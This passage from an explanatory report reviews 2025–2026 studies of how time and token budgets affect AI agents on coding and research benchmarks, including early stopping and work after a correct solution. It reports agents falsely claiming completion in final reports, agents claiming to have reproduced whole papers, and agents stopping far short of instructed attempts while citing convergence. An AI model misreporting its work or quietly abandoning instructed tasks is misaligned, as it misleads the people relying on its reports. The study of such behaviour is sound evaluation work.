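These results help explain why UK AISI and Irregular saw newer models gain more from large budgets. An older model that cannot solve a task at all gains nothing from extra tokens, so a newer model that can solve it moves further ahead as the budget grows. If newer models were mainly more efficient, older ones would catch up once they had enough tokens. Newer models are ahead only on average, and UK AISI notes that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

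### When the agent lacks a working method

More turns do little to help an agent whose method does not work. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested this with programming languages that hardly anyone uses. The problems were simple, such as sorting a list of numbers, but the languages made them difficult. A Brainfuck program uses only eight different symbols, and a Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can follow in any of four directions.

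An agent could run its program in a local interpreter before submitting it to the hidden tests. The researchers allowed 3, 5, 15, 30 or unlimited local runs per problem, not counting other turns such as file edits. They gave three Claude models 80 problems in each language, with up to three submissions per problem.

| Model | Brainfuck, no limit | Befunge-98, no limit | Effect of more trial runs |
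|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 64 of 80 | 64 of 80 | higher scores in both languages |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 80 | 64 of 80 | higher score in Befunge-98 only |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 | almost none |

In the transcripts, Opus differed by often writing a Python program to generate its Brainfuck code, which let it use named variables and reuse parts that already worked. On one problem, it first submitted 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck it had written directly, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this method, Opus solved only 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems.

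Sonnet could already run as many trials as it wanted, so its low Brainfuck score was not due to a lack of turns. Written advice to use a generator left its score at 12. When the researchers supplied working Python helper code, without any solved problems, Sonnet solved 64. The same code raised Haiku's score only from 4 to 7.

The experiment ran only two sessions for each capped result and one for each result in the table, but a jump from 12 to 64 is unlikely to be due to chance. It also shows that a curve can be flat because the model lacks a method, not only because its turns are capped, so a flat curve does not prove that the model has reached its limit.

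### Runs that last for hours or weeks

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, gives agents far larger budgets than any of the tests above. The agent must rebuild a complete program without seeing the source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its own version against some of the tests at any time. Epoch AI keeps an average of 34% of the tests hidden, and an attempt succeeds only if the new program passes every test.

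In the first set of results, an attempt could use 1 billion tokens, 20 times UK AISI's limit. The largest programs had a separate allowance, and there was no time limit. Epoch's leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, so the attempt was not strictly a success, but Epoch reasonably treats the result as nearly perfect. On one of the largest programs, one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. AI systems could not yet solve the hardest tasks in July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*.

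Epoch points out that many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10, which would have ended the gotree run when it had barely started. But one success at $251 does not show how the score rises between $10 and $251, or whether a different approach could have finished for less.

Memorisation may also have raised the scores, since the original programs are open source and the models have probably seen some of the code in training. Epoch screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering, and failed on others that they did seem to remember, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the successes.

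ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) shows more directly how much scores rise with additional hours. Its 134 tasks range from software and scientific data analysis to games, and an agent can improve its score throughout the run. Five models each attempted every task three times, for 12 hours each time. The table shows the average of the best scores reached so far in each run, out of 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
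|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Every model gained between 7 and 13 points after the first two hours, and most of the gain came early. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between hours 2 and 4, but only 1.5 between hours 8 and 12. The strongest model gained the most, but the other gains did not strictly follow model strength. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gained 11.4 points, almost as many as GPT-5.5, despite starting nearly 11 points lower.

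The researchers found that these averages closely follow an S-shaped curve,

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid / t)^β],

where t is the time spent, S_max is the score the curve approaches but never reaches, t_mid is the time at which the agent gets halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. A rough fit to Opus 4.8's scores gives a ceiling of about 54.3 points, a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.06. With those values, another 12 hours would raise its score from 51.3 to only about 52.8.

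Such a forecast seems fairly safe for an average over many tasks. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours, its typical error over the rest of the 12 hours was below one point, and the same shape fitted runs of up to 72 hours on 18 tasks. The forecast is much less informative about a single task, where an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly.

UK AISI's security scores may follow a similar curve and flatten at budgets larger than those it tested. Each doubling of the budget raised the scores by about the same amount, but the middle of an S-shaped curve also looks almost straight when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. The comparison is loose because one curve uses tokens and the other uses hours.

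### Which tasks benefit from extra turns

UK AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, which fits much of the evidence. An agent attacking a network can see whether it has gained access, and an agent rebuilding a program can compare its output with the original. On HealthBench, however, agents had no tools, and in runs without feedback they could not tell whether their advice met the physicians' criteria.

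Feedback does not fully explain which benchmarks gain from longer runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents had no tools and received no feedback, yet they gained 8.3 points from the larger budget. Perhaps a model can sometimes find a mistake in a calculation by working through it again. On HealthBench, agents received a score after each submission but gained only 0.5 points. McFadyen and colleagues mention that the models may lack the necessary medical knowledge, or that the grader or scaffold may hide improvements.

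An agent may notice an error but be unable to undo it. If it crashes the only machine that leads to the rest of a network, another thousand turns will not help unless it can restart that machine. UK AISI expects that some long runs continue after such an unrecoverable error or follow a route that cannot succeed.

Long runs also let an agent build on its earlier work. *EdgeBench* tests this directly on 17 tasks. Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, each from scratch. The continuous run scored 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the separate attempts. Both used the same total time, so the difference comes from keeping the files, results and feedback from earlier work.

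Scores depend on how much of that history the model can see at once. ByteDance Seed ran Opus 4.8 on 42 of the tasks with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though the agent could keep notes and files outside the window in both setups.

Progress in these runs can be slow. In one, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised it by at least a tenth of a point. An agent that forgot its failed attempts would probably have repeated many of them.

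Repeated practice does not always produce this kind of learning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play the same complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, Epoch had seen little evidence that the models learned from experience.

A larger budget can help only if the agent would use it. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs with feedback, 13.2% of attempts on Terminal-Bench ran out of tokens, so some of them might have succeeded with more. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% ran out, so raising the limit beyond 30 million tokens under the same protocol could add at most 0.3 percentage points to the score. Almost all the other SWE-Bench Pro attempts ended because the agent had found a correct solution or kept submitting the same wrong one.

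## Agents that stop before the work is done

Many agents stop long before they have used all the time or tokens available. This is fairly easy to show, but it is much harder to show that they would have scored higher if they had continued.

### Ten hours on offer, three used

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ten hours on one powerful graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular test, such as school mathematics or writing short programs. The agent starts with a raw model and no training code, finds its own data, and hands in the trained model. A timer script shows how much time remains. The raw models average 7.5% across seven tests, the best agent's models 23.2%, and the official versions of the same models 51.1%, so even the best agent had plenty of room to improve.

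Many agents stopped early anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two to three hours, and joelbkr gives a range of around two to four hours for Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-5 Codex models as a group. GPT-5.3 Codex, at its medium reasoning setting, averaged 53 minutes. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but they abandoned the experiment because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour.

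Among agents using the same scaffold, those that ran longer tended to score higher. Rank and colleagues suggest that using more of the available time could raise scores, and joelbkr thinks the agents that stopped early could probably do better. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it, because the agents use different models, and a stronger model may both work longer and be better at training models. Early results may also affect how long an agent works. An agent whose first training run goes well has something to build on, while one whose attempts keep failing may give up, and more hours might not help it.

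The paper also found that agents scored higher with longer time limits. With a limit of one hour, they averaged about 10 to 12%. Claude Opus 4.5's score levelled off after about five hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max's was still improving at ten.

Longer runs did not always help, though. Raising the reasoning setting of GPT-5.3 Codex from medium to high nearly doubled its running time, and its score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%. The same change made GPT-5.1 Codex Max run for five and a half hours instead of four, but its score fell from 19.7% to 17.2%. Rank and colleagues suspect that the longer transcripts forced more compaction. The reasoning setting changes much more than how long an agent works, and scores vary between runs, so neither comparison isolates the effect of working longer.

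Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was the clearest case of wasted time. Many of its runs ended after 30 minutes to three hours, with at least seven hours left, without producing a valid trained model. Continuing would have risked little, since these runs had no usable result to lose.

### Told to make 180 attempts

The PostTrainBench agents had ten hours available but were not told to use them all. In *AgentGA*, by contrast, Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) required an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash to make 180 attempts in a single session at each of 16 past competitions from the data science site Kaggle. The competitions included predicting house prices and demand for rental bikes.

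Fourteen of the 16 agents stopped before making 90% of the attempts the instructions asked for. They made a median of 22.5 attempts, one eighth of the number requested. In one competition, the agent made 29 attempts and called this "a justified early stop".

The agents remembered the instruction. All 14 mentioned the allowance while planning, and 13 noted in a final audit of their own work that they had not used it up. Eleven wrote that this was because their results had converged or any remaining differences were noise.

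There is some reason to doubt them, because eleven of the 14 got their best score in the last fifth of their attempts. If their scores had only fluctuated at random, about three would have done so. But an agent may also stop because it has just had a good result, which would put its best attempt near the end even if it could not have improved much more.

Continuing the search gives better evidence. Tan and colleagues' full system replaces the single session with a series of new agents. Each starts with an empty transcript, can usually read an earlier agent's files, and has to make only three new attempts. Nearly all of them made those three, and full runs reached a median of about 240 attempts. In 11 of the 14 competitions, the full system found a better score on held-back training data than the single agent had reached when it stopped.

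On Kaggle's leaderboards, the full system beat an average of 71.1% of human teams, and the single agent beat 61.2%. The difference is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 22 points. The full system also cost about 20 times as much in model use. Another version, in which every new agent started without access to earlier work, beat 67.3% of teams when it used the whole budget. That suggests a good part of the gain came from making more attempts, although all these results come from one model and one scaffold.

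The single agent sometimes did better than the full system. In one competition, it beat 67.9% of teams, while the full system beat only 26.0%. The competition's test data came from a later period than its training data, but the system scored its attempts on randomly chosen training rows. As the search continued, the score on those rows improved by 10% while the leaderboard result got worse. An agent that stops early may be missing real improvements, or it may be avoiding a long search that would improve only its own score.

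### A typical stopping point for each model

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked coding agents to write programs that play games, including a small dungeon game, StarCraft II and Civilization. The finished program plays without calling the language model. The agents received a description of the game and a way to play it, but no time limit or token budget. When a session ended, the researchers tested the program on games the agent had not seen.

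The researchers separated sessions in which the agent had seen its program succeed from those in which it had not. For the dungeon game, success meant winning at least 95% of a batch of trial games. In 91% of that game's sessions, the agent never reached that win rate, and these sessions tended to end at a particular transcript length, which differed by model. The fitted length ranged from 102,000 input tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol.

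The choice of game made little difference to when a model stopped. For six of the seven models with enough data from several games, the median stopping lengths for different games were within about 15% of each other. Individual sessions with the same model and game could still differ in length by a factor of two or three. Huang and Xiao call the typical length an "effective transcript budget", but they mean this as a statistical description and do not claim to have found a mechanism inside the model that counts tokens.

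Agents that had seen their program succeed usually stopped sooner, after some further polishing. GPT-6 Astra is the extreme case. It ended 14 sessions itself, all after a clear success, and never stopped straight after a failed check. For the other models, the rule that fits best is that a session ends soon after success or at the model's typical length, whichever comes first. This rule predicted new sessions better than length alone for 7 of 10 models. Huang and Xiao devised it after seeing the data, but a separate preregistered analysis was consistent with it.

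In the dungeon game, stopping at the typical length probably lowered scores only slightly. The strongest models reached 90% of their final score within the first 25% to 40% of a session, then stayed at about that level. But on the hardest settings of the larger games, some agents were still winning more games late in the session. If this pattern holds elsewhere, stopping early lowers scores most on tasks that a model can barely do, which are often the ones evaluators most want to measure.

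### Why agents stop

Tan and colleagues suggest that models may treat a task as finished too early because they are trained on long tasks but rarely on ones with hundreds of experiments. The team did not test this. It would fit Huang and Xiao's finding that each model has its own typical run length, but the scaffold, the program that runs the model, could also explain that finding. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, so some of the differences between the two companies' models may come from those programs.

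A full context window does not explain why most of these agents stopped. Tan and colleagues' single agents finished with a median of about 121,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window. In Huang and Xiao's study, the transcript grew long enough to trigger compaction in only 38 of the 330 sessions they plotted.

A long transcript could still affect an agent before it fills the context window. In Civilization, GPT-5.6 Sol went through dozens of compactions and kept working for up to 16 times its typical length. Perhaps replacing the transcript with a summary removes whatever usually leads the model to stop. But Civilization games are also slow, with each trial taking minutes to hours. Neither study varied the context length to test whether it changes when agents stop.

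The dungeon-game sessions give more direct evidence that agents trust weak checks. In 65 of the 91 sessions that agents ended themselves, the final check included no trial games that were new to the agent, so a program tuned to the earlier games would pass easily. When agents predicted how well their finished program would do, they were too optimistic in 18 of 21 cases.

Huang and Xiao tested whether better checks would help. They paused sessions partway through and continued each in two copies, one with the same trial games and one with new ones. With Claude Fable 5, the copy with new games produced the better program in all nine pairs that finished, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 showed no clear gain, but most of its programs were already close to perfect. Claude Sonnet 5 also showed no clear gain, and in several of its sessions the agent never used the checks. The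 experiment shows that weak checks can hold an agent back, but because it measured the quality of the final program, it doesn't show that better checks make an agent work longer.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in coding agents that had to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. For tasks that started from nothing, the researchers gave the builder written requirements and two example cases, then tested its work on six hidden cases. Eleven of the builders' 50 runs ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but those 11 averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Relying on the examples could therefore lead a builder to think it was finished when it wasn't.

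Outright false claims were less common. Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports with the builders' own records and found false claims of completion in nine. Asking builders to write more test cases and run their agent from start to finish made no clear difference. Average scores rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task and from 29.6 to 31.2 on another, but with only three runs per condition, these gains could easily be due to chance.

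More time did not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the ten agents and let each work for 1,500 seconds per case instead of 600. None of them reached the new limit, yet a third of the runs on hidden cases produced no valid result. The researchers changed the requirements at the same time, so this does not isolate the effect of the limit. But only 15 of the 270 earlier runs had reached 600 seconds, so time was rarely the obstacle in the first place. (This limit applied to the agents that the builders delivered, and the builders had a separate budget for their own work.)

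None of these causes explains very well why Qwen3.6, another model in the study, stopped. On the ten tasks that asked for changes to an existing agent, it never submitted anything, and it typically ended its session right after announcing a plan. Some scaffolds end the run when a reply contains no action. Under those scaffolds, a model that writes out its plan without calling a tool in the same reply would stop by accident. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also submitted nothing on six of the ten tasks, but on most of those it worked until its budget ran out.

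### Taking away the exit

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tried preventing agents from stopping early, the obvious remedy for the problem. Each agent had to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours per paper. The score is the weighted share of a long list of requirements that the agent's code meets.

The standard agent could end its run at any time. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did so early, claiming that it had reproduced the whole paper or had met a problem it could not solve. Starace and colleagues then built a second version, IterativeAgent, which cannot end its run before the time is up. It also prompts the model to work on one small piece at a time.

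| Model | Score when it could finish early | Score when it could not |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

Switching from the standard agent to the other one more than tripled the score of OpenAI's o3-mini and nearly doubled o1's, but lowered Claude's. An evaluator who used only the standard agent would conclude that Claude was clearly better than o1 at this work, but the other agent's results would lead them to the opposite conclusion.

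The second version changed the prompts as well as removing the exit, so the table cannot show how much each change mattered. Claude rarely stopped early, so it had little to gain from losing the exit, and the new prompts may have suited it badly. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude would come out ahead again with the exit removed and the original prompts kept, but they did not test this.

Preventing an agent from stopping early also doesn't guarantee progress. o1 scored 24.4% with a 12-hour limit and 26.0% with 36 hours, and most of its gains came in the first hour. Starace and colleagues think the model was good at writing a lot of code quickly but could not work out how to improve it afterwards. These models are old, and joelbkr expects that models from April 2026 could make much better use of a large budget, but the PaperBench results do not test that.

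Tan and colleagues' system keeps work going with a series of new agents. Each has a small task that it can finish, so none has to continue after it would have stopped. This also avoids one very long transcript, although each new agent has to put some effort into finding out what earlier ones did.

### Submitting again

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much their agents improved by submitting again, with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct. The table shows how many points the success rate rose between the first submission and the end of the run.

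| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench (hard) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |

Agents that declared themselves finished were therefore often wrong, and could find a correct answer if the scaffold sent them back. Sending them back also helped on HealthBench, although a much larger token budget added almost nothing to the score there. Most of the gain came within three submissions, which can fit in the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues also converted the HealthBench scores to pass or fail for this comparison, so a small improvement could turn a fail into a pass.

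The figures without feedback still include runs in which the agent later replaced its correct answer. This matters most on HealthBench, where a user who took the last answer would miss part of the gain. On SWE-Bench Pro, a developer could expect to get most of the gain by asking the agent to look again.

Even with 999 submissions available, most agents soon ran out of ideas. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, more than nine in ten runs without feedback ended because the agent kept repeating essentially the same answer. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of runs without feedback used up all their tokens. Forcing an agent to continue after it first decides to stop can't make it think of something new.

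Newer models gained less from resubmitting on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, probably because they solved more tasks on the first try. This pattern is rough because it is based on only six models.

### Is it fair to tell the agent whether it was right?

Feedback made by far the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Agents got about 24% of the questions right with their first submission. By the end of the run, this had risen to about 33% without feedback and almost 50% with it.

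However, a user with an unsolved problem could not provide this feedback. An agent with feedback can also rule out wrong answers one by one, which helps when few answers are plausible.

Feedback also affects when agents stop. An agent that is confident in a wrong answer will repeat it until the run ends, unless feedback shows that it needs to look for another. With feedback, a correct answer ends the run, so the agent does not have to judge its own work. Successful runs on Humanity's Last Exam took slightly more submissions with feedback than without it, which suggests that feedback mainly kept agents searching for longer and did not lead them to the answer faster.

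The objection is weaker when an agent would get the feedback in real use anyway. McFadyen and colleagues give the examples of running code, checking a formal proof, and using tools whose results are grounded in something external. Withholding feedback in these cases could make the test less realistic.

Software falls somewhere in between, because a developer can run the project's tests but not a benchmark's hidden ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain from resubmitting was 12.7 points without feedback from the hidden tests and 16.0 points with it, so most of the gain did not depend on that feedback.

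The same idea can work in everyday coding. A developer can set a goal, such as all tests passing, and have a script run the tests each time the agent reports that it is finished. If any fail, the script sends the agent the error messages and has it continue. It helps to have the script decide when the work is done, because Tan and colleagues' agents stopped even though their own audits showed they had fallen far short of 180 attempts.

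Such a goal prevents early stopping only as well as its check detects unfinished work. If "1,200" were the script's only test, the half-fixed price function from the earlier example would pass and the agent could stop.

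## Agents that keep working after the solution is right

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and carry on after its solution is correct. Suppose the agent in the price example had removed every comma on its third turn. The function would have been right from then on, and later turns could only have checked it, tidied it or broken it. The agent has no access to the hidden tests that would confirm this, so some checking is sensible. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how often it improves the result and how often it does damage.

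### Long runs fail more often, but length may not be the cause

Comparing long runs with short ones is a misleading way to measure the effect of extra work. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 20 programming projects, such as a bookstore management system, and analysed the runs of five models in Claude Code. Projects that took more turns tended to get lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.67, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. The correlation between tokens used and score was −0.73.

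These figures compare different projects, so they don't show that extra turns lower the score. Hard projects take more turns and get lower scores, which would produce a negative correlation even if every extra turn helped. Lu and colleagues read long runs as a sign of difficulty. They also conclude that agents struggle to turn long runs into progress, which may be true but doesn't follow from the correlation.

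An invented example shows how far this can go.

| Task | 20-turn runs that succeed | 60-turn runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Hard | 0 of 5 | 4 of 20 |
| Both | 16 of 25 (64%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

The longer runs do better on each task but worse overall, because most of them are attempts at the hard one.

Something similar seems to happen in real data. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs are between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares runs by 19 agents on 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. Within the same task, the pattern reverses and the successful runs are longer. This doesn't show that length helps either, because the successes and failures come from different agents, and the stronger agents may take more turns.

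An evaluator could set a cap too low by assuming that short runs succeed more often because they are short. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a DeepSeek agent answering difficult search questions succeeded in 97% of the runs that ended within 20 actions, but in only 24 of the 170 that took 61 to 100. A cap of 20 actions would not raise the overall success rate to 97%, because it would turn those 24 successes into failures and the other 146 runs would still fail.

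### Comparing each run with itself

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, avoid this problem by comparing each run with a shortened version of itself, so that the task and the model are the same on both sides. Their method has three steps:

1. They start from the original code and execute the agent's recorded commands again in order, without calling the model. After each command, they save the current patch. (For newer runs, they saved the patches during the run.)
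2. They run the hidden tests on every distinct patch.
3. They add up the cost of all model calls up to each command.

They measure cost in units of one ordinary input token:

cost = uncached input + 0.1 × cached input + 4 × output.

Suppose an agent has used 40,000 uncached tokens, 600,000 cached tokens and 5,000 output tokens when its tests first pass. The cost so far is 40,000 + 60,000 + 20,000 = 120,000 units. If the full run costs 205,000 units, stopping then would save 41%. The hidden tests show whether stopping then would also have changed the result.

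An evaluator can use such a record to test any early-stopping rule without running the model again. The test is exact if the rule only ends the run or chooses one of the patches made so far. The agent then receives the same messages as it would without the rule, and so behaves the same way, until the rule ends the run.

This no longer holds if the rule changes anything the agent sees or does earlier. An agent told in its prompt to submit after a passing test may write different code from the start. Replay can't evaluate a new prompt, a question asked during the run, or additional training, so Yang and colleagues tested prompts and training with new runs. Similarly, the simulated budgets described earlier are exact only for a limit the agent doesn't know about.

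The replay must also reproduce the original run. Its final patch matched the original in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, and the researchers left out the other three. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that every earlier patch matched too.

Comparing each run with itself also removes most of the noise. With two runs per task, Yang and colleagues needed 56 tasks to detect a two-point change in the success rate. Comparing separate runs would take 1,184 tasks, more than twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

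### What happens after the tests pass

The main experiments ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent. SWE-agent adds a file viewer and an editor, and has the agent review its work before submitting. Yang and colleagues counted a self-test whenever the agent ran the repository's own tests after changing the code.

| After the first passing self-test | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
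|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached one | 60% | 90% |
| Further commands | 18 | 44 to 51 |
| Share of those runs' cost | 42% | 66% |
| Runs that submitted the same patch | 80–87% | 55–58% |

In mini-SWE-agent, the agent spent most of the extra commands on further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. It usually submitted the patch it already had, so the extra work added cost without changing the result. In SWE-agent, it revised the patch in nearly half the runs.

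A passing self-test doesn't prove that the patch is right. In about 30% of the runs, the patch failed the hidden tests when the self-test passed. Even when the agent had run the file to which the benchmark later adds the hidden tests, 28% of the patches failed. Continuing rarely fixed a wrong patch in mini-SWE-agent, where only 2 to 6% of the runs with a passing self-test had a wrong patch at that point and a right one later.

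### Stopping after two passes

The paper's main rule submits the patch once the repository's tests have passed twice with no change to the patch in between. In a test on 386 new mini-SWE-agent runs, the rule cut costs by 23% and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point.

Yang and colleagues used a non-inferiority test. They decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 2 points, and required the whole 95% confidence interval to stay within that margin. The rule did not meet this requirement, so the true loss could be more than 2 points. Stopping at the first passing test saved more, between 24 and 31%, but lost up to 3.9 points.

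The result also depended on how the researchers recorded patches. Their first method left out staged changes, which are edits the agent has marked for its next commit, so some finished patches looked empty and counted as failures. This made full runs look worse than they were. Under that scoring, the rule did not appear to lower the score, and it passed the test. The loss of 1.0 point appeared only after a correction, and the corrected scoring still leaves out new files.

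The researchers also used the hidden tests to calculate, in hindsight, the most that any stopping rule could save. A perfect rule that could stop a run only when a self-test passed would save 25% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent and 57% in SWE-agent without losing any successes. A perfect rule that could stop after any command would save 75% in mini-SWE-agent. Of those 75 points, 39 come from ending successful runs as soon as the patch is right, and 36 from giving up at once on the 30% of runs that never succeed. It's harder to see how an agent could recognise those hopeless runs than how it could recognise finished ones.

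### When later changes help

The rule that waits for two passes cost more successes in SWE-agent than in mini-SWE-agent, and some simple algebra shows why. For each run, let Q_stop be 1 if the patch at the stopping point passes the hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q_end be the same for the final patch. Stopping early changes the result of that run by

Q_stop − Q_end.

This is zero if the rule never applies, because the run then continues to its normal end. It is also zero if the patch doesn't change after the stopping point. Only runs in which the rule applies and the patch later changes can make a difference. Let

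- r be the share of runs in which the rule applies
- u be the share of those runs in which the patch later changes
- δ be the net repairs per change: among the runs counted in u, the share in which a wrong patch becomes right minus the share in which a right patch becomes wrong

The runs that matter make up r × u of the total, and stopping early loses δ successes in each of them on average. The change in the success rate is therefore

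ΔQ = −r × u × δ.

| | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applies (r) | 0.88 | about 0.43 |
| Patch later changes (u) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Net repairs per change (δ) | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Change in success rate | −2.8 points | −0.3 points |

The 0.43 is approximate because it is derived from the other three numbers in its column. The rule applies in about 340 of the 386 SWE-agent runs. The patch later changes in about 136 of those, and the changes fix about 11 more runs than they break, or 2.8% of all 386.

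A typical change helped about equally in both scaffolds, but the agent made changes far more often in SWE-agent, where its runs were nearly twice as long and it tested its work more. After its first passing self-test, the agent fixed 24 wrong patches and broke 3 right ones. This later work was worthwhile, though SWE-agent's runs also cost 2.6 times as much.

The gap between the scaffolds is probably smaller than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues had used nearly half of the mini-SWE-agent runs to design the rule, and on those runs it raised the success rate by 0.7 points. On the remaining runs, which cover the same 193 tasks as the SWE-agent runs, the reported losses average about 1.3 points. The 2.8-point loss is also uncertain, with a standard error of 1.3 points.

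With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent, later changes did more harm than good, with a net repair per change of −0.18. Stopping after two passes therefore raised the success rate by 0.9 points and saved 13.5% of the cost, while stopping at the first pass raised the success rate by 1.7 points. These gains come from very few runs. By the formula, the patch changed after the second pass in about 5% of the 229 runs, or roughly a dozen, and the net difference was about two successes. The results suggest that continuing didn't help this model much, but they don't show that it reliably makes results worse.

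An evaluator can measure r, u and the saving from ordinary runs, but measuring δ requires the hidden tests. The sign of δ can differ between models, so a rule that is harmless for one may not be for another. The rule hardly ever applied to four of the eight models in the study, because they rarely saw the repository's tests pass. Qwen3-Coder, for example, mostly checked its work with its own scripts. Accepting such scripts as evidence isn't a safe substitute. When Yang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.6-27B, it lost 8.7 points if it stopped after one successful check and 5.7 if it stopped after two.

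### Asking the agent to stop

Letting the agent decide when to stop would be simpler, but the agent was bad at this. Yang and colleagues replaced the instruction to test edge cases with one to submit once the relevant tests passed, which saved only 8.4%.

They also asked the agent, at its first passing self-test, whether it would submit now. It agreed in only 6 to 7% of 439 cases. When it chose to continue, its patch already passed the hidden tests 61 to 72% of the time. A fresh copy of the same model, shown only the issue, the patch and the test result, judged somewhat better and saved 14.0%. The rule that counts two passes saved 20.8% on the same runs.

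Training the agent to stop sooner worked better than asking it to. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs, cut off at the second pass, to teach it to submit at that point. Over six repetitions of the training, the agent saved 30% and lost 1.2 points on average, but individual results ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.2, so it isn't clear that the agent can stop sooner without losing points.

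These results may not carry over to the strongest models. All eight models were open, four of them from the Qwen family, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could. Runs in mini-SWE-agent were also limited to 250 steps, so the study can't show what an agent would do over thousands of turns.

### The same pattern in closed models

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) included two closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. It also scored every patch with the hidden tests, but counted the steps after the first correct patch, whether or not the agent had any evidence that it was correct.

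In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, Haiku took a median of 10 more steps after its first correct patch, and these steps made up a median of 54% of the run. For Luna, the figures were 6 steps and 36%. In the main experiments, which used two open models on two benchmarks, the median share ranged from 35% to 60%. The limits were 100 steps for the closed models and up to 250 for the open ones, so these runs were also fairly short.

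Some of these steps are useful. In many runs, the agent's first edit to the source code was already correct, but it had no way to know that without testing. Checks such as running tests made up 48 to 63% of the later steps. The later steps also take up a larger share of the computation than of the step count, because the transcript keeps growing. With the open model Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Verified, the input was typically 78% longer at the last step than when the patch first became correct.

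Most runs that reached a correct patch kept it to the end, but between 1 and 8% finished with a broken version. Laguna had the most trouble on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. Of its runs that reached a correct patch there, the agent later broke the patch in 39%, then repaired it in 31% and submitted a wrong patch in the other 8%.

Cim and colleagues' method can show only the harm from continuing, because a patch that already passes the hidden tests can't score higher. Yang and colleagues start from a passing self-test, when the patch may still be wrong, so they also count repairs. Yang and colleagues' method is the fairer test of whether an agent should have stopped, because it uses only what the agent could see at the time.

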